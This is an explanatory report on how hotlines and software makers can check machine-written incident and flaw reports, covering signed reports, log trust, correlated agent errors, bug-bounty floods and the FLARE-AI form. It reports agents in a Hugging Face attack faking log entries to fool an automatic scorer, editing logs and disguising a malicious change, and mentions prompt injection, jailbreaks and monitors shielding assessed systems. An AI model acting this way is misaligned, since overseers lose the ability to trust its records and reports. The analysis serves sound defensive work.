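A hotline would need someone to vouch for the key used to sign a report. Alder could register a company key with the hotline and let its agents sign with it, so that a valid signature showed that a report came from Alder's systems. The signature wouldn't show which model wrote the text, but the company that supplies the model could confirm this if it keeps a record of what the model produced for Alder and when. Each of these steps would reduce anonymity, a drawback that Chan and colleagues noted.

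Records can also help trace a message to the agent that sent it. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action that posted the message for 93 and attributed another six to agents in their collection. They could do this because OpenAI had given them the transcripts. If the hotline doubts that Alder's agent sent a report, it can ask Alder to find where the agent's log records sending it, but it depends on Alder to look.

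### Whether the log can be trusted

An agent's log supports its report much better if the agent could not have altered the log. Log lines that the agent pastes into its report aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same source as the rest of the text.

At least 96 of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack, or about 7%, contained entries that the agents had falsified. These entries showed a command and its result when the agent had arranged for something else to happen. The examples that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than people. The researchers couldn't rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

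Agents also deleted or edited log files that they could reach. This didn't change the transcripts, which OpenAI's systems recorded separately, but the same agents did manage to feed false entries into them. A log that an agent can't edit may still be wrong if the agent controls what goes into it.

Alder's evidence is fairly good by this standard. The file-transfer tool wrote its own log and, as far as anyone knows, neither Alder's agent nor Birch's had any part in it. The recipient should still ask a person at Alder to get the log lines directly from the tool. A match with Birch's agent log would settle most doubts, because a single agent would find it hard to fake records made by two separate systems.

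### Fifty reports from one model

Suppose Alder runs fifty copies of its agent, and all fifty read the log and report Birch. A hotline shouldn't treat these reports as overwhelming evidence, as it would if it just counted them. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose an agent reads 1,000 logs that contain something suspicious, of which 100 record a real intrusion and 900 have an innocent explanation. It reports 80 of the real intrusions and 90 of the innocent cases. The recipient of any one report therefore has a 47% chance (80 in 170) of dealing with a real intrusion.

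A second agent could run on a different model and work from a different record of the same events. If it is equally accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first agent's, both will report 64 of the real intrusions and nine of the innocent cases. The chance that an event is real rises to 88% when both agents report it, and to 98% when a third agent of this kind reports it too.

If fifty copies of one model read the same log lines, however, and the first misreads a harmless line because of its wording, the others will probably misread it too. In the extreme case, all fifty make identical mistakes, and the recipient is back at 47%.

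The truth is probably in between, since the same model can give different answers on different runs. Suppose half of the 90 false alarms were one-off slips and half came from logs that this model misreads every time. Agreement among fifty copies would remove the slips but leave the other 45 false alarms. If all the copies also catch the same 80 real intrusions, then 80 of the 125 alarms they agree on, or 64%, are real.

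| What the recipient has | Real intrusions reported | Innocent cases reported | Chance that the event is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Two reports, unrelated mistakes | 64 | 9 | 88% |
| Three reports, unrelated mistakes | 51 | 1 | 98% |
| Fifty copies, identical mistakes | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| Fifty copies, half the mistakes shared | 80 | 45 | 64% |

The last figure would still be 64% with a thousand copies of the same agent. Two agents with separate sources and separate weaknesses provide better evidence than any number of copies.

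Survey statisticians face a related problem, because people from the same household tend to give similar answers. If n answers have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. Fifty reports would therefore count as about two independent reports if their average correlation were 0.5, and about 1.1 if it were 0.9. The formula concerns the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide here, and no one seems to have measured the correlation between agents' incident reports.

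Agents in the Hugging Face attack shared a mistaken belief. About 95% of them were copies of one OpenAI research model. Agents read the paper that introduced the test and concluded from it that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but hundreds of agents organised days of work around avoiding it. Their agreement was not evidence that the check existed.

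The agents did better when they observed different things. When some of their working environments began to reset without warning, an early theory was that a shortage of memory caused the resets. The theory lost support after other agents reported resets in environments with plenty of memory. Copies of one model can correct each other if they make separate observations. Fifty copies at fifty companies, each reporting an intrusion from its own log, would give a recipient far more evidence than fifty copies at Alder, though any blind spot in the model would still affect them all.

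A second report from a different model adds some evidence, but recipients shouldn't treat it as independent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of many models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

People who use AI to check reports face the same difficulty. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. In one case, an attacking agent had put a harmless-looking description on a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, and both analysis agents that reviewed it took the attackers' point of view. The first failed to make clear that the description was deceptive. The second, which the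 investigators asked afterwards, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

Wijk told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was above all "very credulous". The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident they would have caught it if it had. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt expects the problem to get worse, because future agents may have more reason to sabotage an investigation. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes research on whether AI monitors would shield the systems they assess, though critics think the experiment's design may explain the result.

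A recipient can allow for much of this by recording which model wrote each report and which log it had read, and counting reports that share both as one. It can also keep the number of copies, which helps show whether the model reads the log the same way each time or made a one-off mistake. Before treating the event as confirmed, the recipient should look for support from a person, or at least from another system's records.

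### False reports from manipulated agents

All of this assumes that an agent's mistakes are its own, but an outsider can also use prompt injection to make an agent send a false report. The same planted text can produce many false reports if many agents read it.

Such reports would pass most of the checks described so far. The signatures would be valid, because Alder's agents really sent them. The agent logs would be intact and show each agent reading something alarming and reacting to it. The agents might even run on several different models. Multiplayer.it's *Ora gli agenti IA possono segnalarsi tra loro e denunciare comportamenti pericolosi* warns that agents can be wrong and that others can manipulate their reports. It advises recipients to verify every report before relying on it.

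Cedar can check the report about Birch directly. Its own storage system shows whether anyone opened the folder that night, and with which key.

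## Software vulnerability reporting and the flood of machine-written reports

Software makers have taken reports of security flaws from strangers for decades. They rarely need to trust the sender, because a good report explains how to trigger the flaw and the maker can try it. AI tools now write a large share of these reports, so this field has more experience with machine-written reports in bulk than any other.

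### From a private report to a CVE number

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit. The maintainers of curl, the transfer program that agents use to write to agenthotline.ai, publish every step they take when somebody finds one.

Under curl's disclosure policy, anyone who finds a serious flaw reports it privately on HackerOne, a commercial platform that passes such reports to software makers. Only a handful of trusted people can read the report there. A member of the security team replies to confirm that a human has seen it. The team then investigates and, if it rejects the claim, explains why.

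Checking a report mostly means reproducing the flaw. The finder supplies a reproducer, a small program or script that triggers the flaw, and the team runs it. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, asks every reporter for one, because without it his team has to write its own.

If the flaw is real, the team rates its severity, fixes it and gives it a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. This public catalogue gives each known flaw one number, so that everyone who discusses or repairs it knows they mean the same flaw. Many makers, including curl and Apple, assign numbers for their own products. They often reserve a number long before the public can look it up. MITRE's *CVE-2026-43760* (2026) records a flaw in Apple's macOS. Apple reserved the number on 1 May and published the entry on 27 July, when it released the fix.

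The curl team publishes an advisory alongside the fixed version. It also publishes every report after handling it, including rejected ones, so outsiders can judge whether the team treated the reporters fairly.

A reporter who disagrees can appeal to MITRE, which settles disputes over CVE numbers. One reporter did so in February 2026, after curl's maintainers fixed the bug he had reported but refused to give it a CVE number because they thought it was almost impossible to exploit. MITRE asked the maintainers for their reasons three times and sided with them on 24 June. The process was slow, but it gave the reporter a second opinion from outside the project.

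### The 90-day limit and CERT/CC

In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw keeps the details private while the software's maker works on a fix. They need a date when the secrecy ends, and this deadline, customarily 90 days, gives a slow maker a reason to hurry. Nextcloud, which makes file-sharing software, aims to fix a flaw within 90 days of triage and asks reporters to keep the details private until it releases a fix or the 90 days run out.

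Apple tells researchers in its bounty guidelines that it resolves most reports within 90 days, and that anyone who publishes a vulnerability before Apple fixes it loses the reward.

The finder of a flaw can work with one maker without help, but the same flaw may affect dozens of products that share code. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University handles these cases. Its experts review a report and, if it deserves action, arrange disclosure with all the affected makers. They can also issue CVE numbers and publish notes that warn users. The university's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes how CERT/CC now also reviews AI flaws reported through a website called FLARE-AI.

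### Invented flaws and the end of some bounties

Many software makers pay for reports through a bug bounty, a standing offer of money for each confirmed flaw. Stenberg wrote that curl's bounty drew almost 600 reports in a little over six years, or about two a week. Then people began asking AI models to find flaws and submitting whatever the models produced, including reports of flaws in code that didn't exist.

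Stenberg tried several defences before he gave up on the bounty. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 and moved its reports to GitHub. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) admitted that the move to GitHub was a mistake. From 1 March, the project took reports on HackerOne again, without rewards.

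Others had the same trouble that spring. Bugcrowd, a bounty company, told the Financial Times that the number of reports it received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most were false, according to National Technology News' *Bug bounty programmes strained by ‘never ending’ AI reports*. Nextcloud, which had paid up to $10,000 for a flaw, announced on 21 April that it had discontinued its bounty. A day later it changed the wording to "temporarily suspended" and blamed the number of illegitimate AI-generated reports. It hopes to resume payments once there is a reliable way to filter them, and has raised the matter with HackerOne.

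HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that software companies pay into, stopped taking submissions around the start of April, according to Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* (2026). The fund had put 80% of its payouts toward finding flaws and 20% toward repairs, and HackerOne thought this balance had to change because AI had made flaws easier to find.

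Apple kept its bounty, but in June 2026 it limited how many reports a researcher can have open at once and introduced a 30-day cool-off period, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*, which draws on the Financial Times.

The cap soon kept Apple from receiving a report of a serious flaw. Bynario, a seven-person security start-up, used ChatGPT to find more than 50 macOS bugs in three weeks, including one that could give an attacker unrestricted access to a Mac. Bynario couldn't report that bug because it had reached the limit after sending Apple eight reports in 2025 and five in 2026, according to MacRumors' *Apple Limits Bug Bounty Submissions After Flood of AI Slop* (2026). Its chief executive put the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*. Apple contacted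 Bynario after the Financial Times learned of the case.

Accounts differ on what happened to the flaw. MacRumors reported in early August that Apple was still reviewing Bynario's findings, while TechRadar's *A potentially dangerous macOS security flaw went unreported* links the delay to CVE-2026-43760, which Apple had fixed in July. The two outlets may well be describing different flaws.

Apple lets researchers ask for a higher limit. But a company that caps reports because it can't read them all has to read those requests promptly, or the cap will keep out the researchers whose reports it needs most.

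### Real flaws in unmanageable numbers

*High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) describes the reports that curl received after March as both more numerous and higher in quality. daily.dev's summary of the post, also titled *High-Quality Chaos*, puts the share of reports that the team confirmed as vulnerabilities at about 15% to 16%. By late May the project was getting more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

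Ending the payments probably helped, but the AI tools were improving over the same months. Maintainers of dozens of other projects, including the Linux kernel and Firefox, noticed the same change, and it is unlikely that all of them had just cancelled a bounty. But Apple, which still pays up to $2 million for some attacks, was complaining of invented bugs as late as August, so money seems to attract junk reports even when the tools are good.

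In November, Stenberg wrote in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far in 2026, compared with 188 published in all the years up to May. All of the hundreds of reports in recent months had involved AI to some extent. Most of the flaws were minor, but in September a researcher at Anthropic used the company's code scanner to find one of the worst in years. The flaw could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks.

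Many people tell Stenberg to ignore machine-written reports. He answers that this would leave his users exposed to real flaws, which attackers would also find because anyone can run the same tools. Apple has taken a similar approach in practice. Its iOS 26.6 update fixed almost 90 vulnerabilities and credited Claude and OpenAI's Codex Security with finding some of them.

AI tools still exaggerate what they find. When somebody scanned curl with Anthropic's Mythos model in May, it listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the curl team accepted only one. In November, Anthropic's scanner sent 45 claims in a single email. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The remaining claim had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the weakness it described. In total, 41 of the 45 claims identified real problems, but far fewer were right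 about how serious the problem was.

That leaves the maintainers with a lot of careful reading. They took July 2026 off from vulnerability reports, although the CVE rules require them to answer some critical ones within 72 hours. No emergency came up. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he couldn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything from it.

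The flood of reports continued, and on 26 October the project began asking people to file low- and medium-severity flaws in public. These had recently made up over 90% of submissions. Outsiders can now help to assess and fix them, but attackers can read about a flaw before a fix is available. The maintainers accepted this risk because the flaws are less serious. A hotline that receives reports about named companies would find it harder to publish minor reports before checking them, because even a minor accusation may be false.

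### The arithmetic of triage

Filtering is hard when few reports are true, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a recipient gets 10,000 reports, of which 100 (1%) are true. A filter that passes 90% of the true reports and 5% of the 9,900 false ones lets through 90 true reports and 495 false ones, so about 15% of the reports it passes are true.

This filter removes more than nine-tenths of the reading and raises the share of true reports from 1% to 15%. Most of the remaining reports are still false because false reports outnumbered true ones by 99 to one at the start.

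The table shows the effect of changing the filter or the number of machine-written reports. The last column assumes that one person spends half an hour on each report and works 40 hours a week.

| Case | True reports passed | False reports passed | Share true | Weeks of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 reports, original filter | 90 | 495 | 15% | 7 |
| Filter passes 99% of true reports | 99 | 495 | 17% | 7 |
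| Filter passes 1% of false reports | 90 | 99 | 48% | 2 |
| Ten times as many reports, still 1% true | 900 | 4,950 | 15% | 73 |
| Ten times as many reports, still 100 true | 90 | 4,995 | 2% | 64 |
| The same 100,000, filter passes 1% of false reports | 90 | 999 | 8% | 14 |

The reader's work depends much more on how many false reports the filter lets through than on how many true ones it catches, so a recipient short of staff will be tempted to set the filter to block more false reports, even if it also loses more true ones.

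If the number of reports grows tenfold and the new ones are as good as the old, the share of true reports stays at 15%, but one reader would need well over a year to get through them. If the new reports are all false, the share drops to 2%. To bring it back to 15%, the filter would have to let through only one in 200 false reports. The senders can also make the filter less effective by testing their reports on a similar one first and submitting only those that pass.

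Curl's experience was close to the first kind of flood. Its team confirmed about 15% of reports in the spring, the same share as in the example, and many of the rest pointed to ordinary bugs worth fixing. A small team could handle two such reports a week, but by Stenberg's account, more than one a day wore the maintainers out. True reports may therefore overwhelm a recipient that plans only for false ones.

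The original filter also rejects ten true reports, which the recipient will have trouble finding among the 9,415 rejected. Rereading 100 of those at random gives only about a one in ten chance of finding any of the ten. Letting senders appeal works better, because someone whose true report was rejected has a reason to complain.

### Whom each defence keeps out

Quotas take the recipient almost no effort to run. They most restrict whoever finds the most vulnerabilities, as Bynario learned, and someone with many accounts can get around them more easily. For AI agents, a quota would have to apply to the operator, since an operator can start a thousand agents as easily as one. An honest agent would then have to wait to report if its company had used up its quota.

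Reputation scores let a recipient read reports from proven reporters first. Nextcloud takes ten points from anyone who sends a low-effort AI report and may suspend them, and GitHub has introduced tiers that separate verified researchers from the rest. Under these systems, newcomers' reports are read last. Newcomers are a large group, and most of curl's reports come from people who have never sent it one before. A new agent has no record of its own, so it would have to rely on its operator's, which it couldn't do while reporting anonymously.

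A recipient could also demand a deposit and return it if the report was made in good faith. At $10 each, the 9,900 false reports in the example would cost their senders $99,000. But a deposit keeps out people with little money or no way to pay online, and it deters honest people who are unsure. An agent can pay only if its operator gives it a budget, which a dishonest operator won't do. Paying also tends to reveal who the sender is.

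For software, the best single defence is probably to require a working demonstration. Nextcloud accepts only problems that reporters have reproduced themselves and documented with screenshots. Apple asks for a working exploit or a reliable proof of concept, and after repeated invalid reports it may stop processing a researcher's submissions for 180 days. It makes an exception for a report that captures a Target Flag, a value Apple places where an attacker can read it only by getting past the protection. The flag lets Apple check the claim quickly, whatever it thinks of the sender. According to eSecurity Planet's *Apple Caps Open Bug-Bounty Reports After Surge in Unvalidated AI Findings*, AI-assisted findings remain eligible as long as the researcher has tested them.

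This rule turns away people who saw something go wrong but can't make it happen again. AI has made the rule easier to meet. Stenberg finds that a reproducer now takes a prompt or two, so having one no longer proves that somebody thought about the report. Anthropic's 45 claims came with reproducers, but the maintainers still had to decide one by one which mattered.

Automated triage could take over some of that work. Apple still relies mainly on people to check reports but has begun to use AI to sort through them. Such a filter could easily drop a true report because it describes something unusual or is poorly written, and neither the sender nor the recipient would know. The filter may also miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the report, as happens when copies of one agent misread the same log.

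A project that stops paying for reports, as curl did, loses people who live on bounties. Some will look elsewhere, and a few may sell flaws to the buyers that Bynario's chief executive had in mind when he priced his own. A project like curl can still get reports because many people examine it for free, but a little-known program that doesn't pay may get none.

### Why an agent's act is hard to reproduce

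Vulnerability reporting works as well as it does because a software flaw usually stays in the program unchanged. The finder can send the maker a copy of the whole setup in which the flaw appears, and the maker can run it and see the same crash.

An agent's past act can be hard to reproduce because it depended on the agent's instructions, the files and messages it had read, the version of the model and some chance. By the time anyone investigates, the operator may have changed the instructions and the developer may have replaced the model. Reproducing the act exactly could also mean committing the same offence again.

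Reruns can miss a real problem by chance. Suppose an agent takes a key it shouldn't use in one run out of 50. If investigators rerun it 50 times under identical conditions, there is a 36% chance that it will behave well every time. They would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the act at least once. So if an operator reruns its agent ten times and can't reproduce the problem, that shows very little.

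A successful rerun proves a flaw by showing that the agent can do what was reported, but it doesn't prove that the agent did it on a particular night. The recipient needs records from the time to establish that, preferably from a system that neither agent could change. A hotline that required a demonstration, as Apple does, would reject most true reports of incidents along with the false ones.

### Alder as a software maker

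Alder makes the file-transfer tool, so here it would receive a report as well as send one. If Alder's agent tells the engineer what it read, she can check in a few minutes whether the tool has a vulnerability. She sets up two test customers, logs in as the second, and tries to open the first one's folder with the first one's key.

If the folder opens, she has to check what Alder promised. Curl's team rejects reports about behaviour that its documentation describes, and Alder could reasonably do the same if it tells customers that a key works for anyone who holds it. If it promised that a key works only for its owner, the tool has a vulnerability. Alder would fix it, ask CERT/CC for a CVE number, and tell its other customers to install the new version. Those customers would benefit even if nobody established what Birch's agent did.

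If the tool had instead worked as designed and Cedar had left its key in a shared folder, Alder would have nothing to fix. The event also would not belong on the CVE list, because an entry describes a product and its affected versions, not a particular action by an agent.

The engineer's report would do badly in any of these programmes because she has only one email about a strange login and can't reproduce it. Nextcloud accepts only problems that the reporter has reproduced, so it would reject her report even though everything in it is true.

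Birch could learn more by testing its agent. It could make a copy of the shared folder, put a dummy key in the copy, and run the agent 150 times. If the agent takes the key, Birch has found a flaw it can work on before the agent handles another customer's files.

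## FLARE-AI: one report sent to several recipients

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets an AI model to do something its developer tried to prevent. Jailbreaks, like many other flaws, often carry over from one company's model to another's because the systems are alike. Yet the person who finds such a flaw often reports it to only one company, which leaves the others exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms to warn a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

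FLARE-AI (Flaw Reporting for AI), released on 1 July 2026, is an open-source website where a reporter fills in one form and can send the report to several recipients. It accepts reports about any general-purpose AI system, including problems that most bug bounties turn away, such as biased answers or a chatbot that reinforces a user's delusions.

### The proposals of March 2025

FLARE-AI carries out part of an older plan. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed that outside testers use a standard flaw report. The report would include how often the bad output appears, because a model may misbehave on only some attempts. Longpre and Appel (2025) summarised the paper's case in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

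They also asked AI companies, many of which offer only an email address, to run disclosure programmes that cover safety as well as security. Testers would use an interface to report flaws anonymously and stay in touch while the company reproduced them. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to everyone affected, set the publication date and handle companies' requests for more time.

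The standard report became FLARE-AI, but the companies' programmes have changed less. Google and OpenAI were already running bounties that covered their AI products in 2023, and Anthropic opened an invitation-only bounty for model safety in 2024, so these can't count as responses to the proposals. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the companies' forms between July 2025 and January 2026 and found that Anthropic's form, Google's form and one of OpenAI's two forms still covered only vulnerabilities.

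### Legal protection for outside testers

Testers can get into trouble for the testing itself, because companies' terms of service may prohibit "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection", and a serious test can involve both. Longpre and Appel therefore asked companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against testers unless there is evidence that they broke the company's rules for research.

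HackerOne, the bounty platform that curl uses, supported the proposals, as Cohen and Sherrets explain in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*. Ilona Cohen, its chief legal and policy officer, was also one of the 34 authors. In January 2026 the company published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard set of commitments for its customers to adopt. According to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* (2026), an adopter commits to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, waive some restrictive terms of service, and support the tester if somebody else makes a legal claim. The article names no company that has adopted the safe harbor.

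The promise covers only AI systems that the adopter owns or controls, so a tester may be unprotected when she reports a flaw that affects several companies' models. Suppose she tries a jailbreak on six companies' models, and only two of the companies have adopted the safe harbour. If she sends one signed report to all six, she tells the other four how she broke their terms. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a reporting system does not settle whether testers are liable, but they changed one field's label from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the first version sounded like a confession by the reporter.

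### An audit of twelve reporting systems

Before building the form, the group compared 12 existing systems. It picked the most discussed ones, so the comparison can't show what a typical AI company offers. Four belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Three more come from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, CERT/CC, and ATLAS, MITRE's collection of attacks on AI systems. The other five are public collections and similar schemes, including the AI Incident Database and an OECD reporting framework that has no public form yet.

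The researchers noted what each system accepts and what happens after submission, then compared the forms field by field. The results below cover seven of those systems and the researchers' own system.

| System | Accepts reports about | Required fields | All fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google | Its own systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
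| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any system | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any system | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any system | 15 | 53 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any system | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Any system | 6 | 17–30 | Yes |

Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports, and the entry for Anthropic may be out of date. In the third quarter of 2026, HackerOne began requiring researchers to verify their identity, according to *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports* (Ng, 2026).

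Longpre and colleagues draw five design challenges from the audit. One is finding the right form. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and even more hadn't heard of coordinators such as CERT/CC. Another is working out what a form covers. Google defines four kinds of prompt attack, but its reward programme accepts reports of only three and directs reports of the fourth elsewhere.

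The third challenge is getting the details a recipient needs. Most forms record little more than the model's name, but a developer also needs to know which version the person used and how they accessed it. Claude, for example, has several versions, and people can use it through Anthropic's website, its programming interface or another company's product.

The fourth is that AI developers rarely share reports with each other. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports to competitors whose models may have the same flaw. Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has disclosed the flaw publicly or soon will, since the urgency of the report depends on it. Only CERT/CC and Google ask for this on their forms.

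The last challenge is that some evidence is itself illegal. Someone who reports that an image generator produces sexual images of children may commit a crime by attaching one. Of the 12 systems, only the AI Incident Database had guidance on this on its form.

### What the experts changed

Between June and August 2025, the group showed prototypes to 49 experts from 32 organisations, including seven AI developers, three security coordinators and two bounty platforms. Security researchers tried the form on real flaws they had found. People who file reports wanted a short form and recipients wanted a detailed one, so FLARE-AI has six required fields and up to 24 optional ones.

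The group used to ask whether an incident was "real-world", but this confused people, so it now asks whether harm has already occurred. It also split the severity rating in two after researchers pointed out that a flattering chatbot may do little harm to each user but a lot to society.

The consultation improved the form but didn't test it independently. Google, Hugging Face and CERT/CC had people among both the experts and the authors, and most of the organisations were North American or European. Longpre and colleagues leave for later research the question of whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

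### Filling in the form

The form has eight steps, starting with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the form stops the report and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, the first two answers determine whether the report is classified as an incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. Reporters see questions about an attacker's methods only if they have said that an attacker could use the flaw.

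In the second step, reporters enter contact details and the affected system. They can also say that they don't know which model they were dealing with. The group added that option because people otherwise picked the wrong model.

Reporters then choose the kind of harm before describing what happened, so that the category guides the description. Choosing psychological harm, for instance, opens narrower options such as harassment. Reporters can also rate how severe and how common the flaw is, say who is affected, and point to a company policy that the behaviour may break. The website shows them the policies for the chosen system.

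Most evidence fields are optional. A reporter can upload files with a note on each, give the steps to reproduce the flaw, and add a session identifier so the developer can find the conversation in its records. Reporters can also state whether and when they plan to publish.

Longpre and colleagues are inconsistent about whether reporters must identify themselves. They include a "reporter identifier" in one list of required fields, but elsewhere say they made contact details optional to avoid discouraging anonymous reporters. The second account fits the rest of the design better.

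### From the form to the recipients

The website turns the answers into a file in JSON, a format that labels each piece of information so that software can read it. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links that software can use to identify, for example, which company makes the model. A recipient's software can sort such reports without anyone retyping them. The group has also designed conversions into the formats that CERT/CC, CISA and others use.

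Software can sort a report only by what the reporter entered. The sample report from Longpre and colleagues describes an attack that copies part of a model's inner workings through ordinary queries. Its system field contains GPT-3.5-Turbo, but its description also names two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. A program that searched the system field for ada or babbage would miss the report.

In the final step, the website preselects recipients based on the reporter's answers, and she chooses which to keep. She can also download the report without sending it to anyone. The full design offers dozens of developers, agencies and databases as recipients, and delivers reports through direct software connections or official email addresses.

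At release, FLARE-AI did much less than that. Zhu and colleagues wrote that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. For all other recipients, the website gave reporters a file and a list of places to send it themselves. This saves them from writing the same account a dozen times, but leaves them with most of the work that FLARE-AI is meant to remove. There appear to be no published figures since then on how many people have used the website or how many recipients have joined.

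CERT/CC has the clearest role of the recipients. According to Carnegie Mellon University, FLARE-AI connects to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure, and a team that specialises in AI security helps review the reports. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads that team and advised on FLARE-AI, points out that a reporter sees a problem in one system and doesn't check other vendors' systems for the same weakness, which her team can do.

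### Publication, duplicates and checking

FLARE-AI has no public list of reports, and by default it doesn't store them. This makes it misleading to compare it to Downdetector, a website that compiles users' reports of service outages, as Knight (2026) does in *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly*. Each recipient decides what to publish under its own rules. Under the design, an incident database would receive only public information, while the developer would receive the full technical details.

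This protects reporters and keeps attackers from finding every unrepaired flaw in one place, but it also limits what the public can learn. Jessica Ji, a researcher at CSET, told Knight that she supports anything that makes AI more transparent. However, outsiders can read a FLARE-AI report only if a recipient publishes it.

Longpre and colleagues promise to replace the reporter's identity with a one-way hash, a code that can't simply be turned back into a name. But their sample report shows the reporter's email address in plain text, so anyone who received that file could read it.

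FLARE-AI largely leaves duplicates to the recipients. Security researchers warned during the consultations that near-identical reports could flood the system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning. The group's list of major changes doesn't include such software. Ng reports that Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency software, recently introduced a tool that flags duplicates before a researcher submits them. Either tool would need access to earlier reports, and the FLARE-AI website doesn't keep any. Each FLARE-AI report has its own identification number, so two recipients can tell when they hold copies of the same one. But if two people report the same flaw separately, their reports will have different numbers.

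Recipients also verify the reports themselves, so a developer might reject a report that CERT/CC accepts. Because the reports aren't public, the reporter may be the only person who knows that they disagreed. The group plans to let recipients send status updates to reporters and coordinators. This requires someone to keep a record of each report and a way to contact the reporter, which will be hard to do while storing nothing.

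### Whether an agent may file a report

Longpre and colleagues neither invite AI agents to report nor exclude them. Zhu and colleagues describe a system that "lets anyone report", apparently with people in mind. An agent that can operate a browser could probably complete the form, but one that can only open pages probably couldn't, because the form requires entering answers and choosing among options.

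An agent could also skip the website and write the JSON file itself, since the code is open and the format is documented, then leave the file for its operator to send. Either way, the report would probably misdescribe its author, because the sample labels the author a "Person" and has no field for the model that wrote the text. Recipients need to know the model so they don't count reports from fifty copies of one agent as fifty independent reports. They may also have their own rules, such as HackerOne's identity check, which an agent can't pass without a person's backing.

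### Alder's report

Alder's agent would have trouble answering the first question, which is only about harm, because it can't know whether Cedar suffered any. Longpre and colleagues also count policy violations as incidents, but if the agent answers no, the website will treat something that has already happened as a possible future problem.

Identifying the affected system is also difficult, because the log shows that the agent belonged to Birch but probably not which company's model it ran on. If Alder's agent marks the system as unknown, the website can't preselect a developer. It could still suggest an incident database and CERT/CC, which might examine how Alder's tool handles keys.

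Birch and Cedar would almost certainly not be on the list, because FLARE-AI sends reports to organisations that build AI models or track their failures. Birch only runs an agent, and Cedar only lost control of a key. Alder's engineer would have to write to both herself. She could attach the file, but two plain sentences asking Cedar's staff to cancel the key would be more useful to them.

FLARE-AI would be more useful once Birch had named its model, because the engineer could then send one report to both the model's developer and CERT/CC. The developer could check whether the model takes keys at other companies, while CERT/CC looked for the same weakness in similar tools. The engineer should take out Cedar's folder names first, because each added recipient gets a copy. The group behind FLARE-AI plans to scan reports for personal information, but the scanner may not flag a folder name as confidential.

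On her own, the engineer has nothing to file, since her login notice gives no sign that an AI system was involved.

### The risks of sending a report widely

Each additional recipient raises the risk that a report's details leak before the flaw is fixed, and this risk grows quickly even when every recipient is careful. As an invented example, if each recipient independently has a 2% chance of leaking the details before the fix, the overall risk is 2% with one recipient and about 22% with 12. In 2025, Longpre and Appel warned that reporting before a fix is riskier when a flaw carries over to other systems.

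Telling only one company is also risky, because an attacker who finds the same flaw can use it on the other 11. The best approach is probably to send the steps for reproducing the flaw to companies that can repair it, and only a short description to a database. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* takes a similar approach. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems from outside, gives developers advance notice of security vulnerabilities, including jailbreaks that work very broadly, and handles most problems with a model's behaviour separately.

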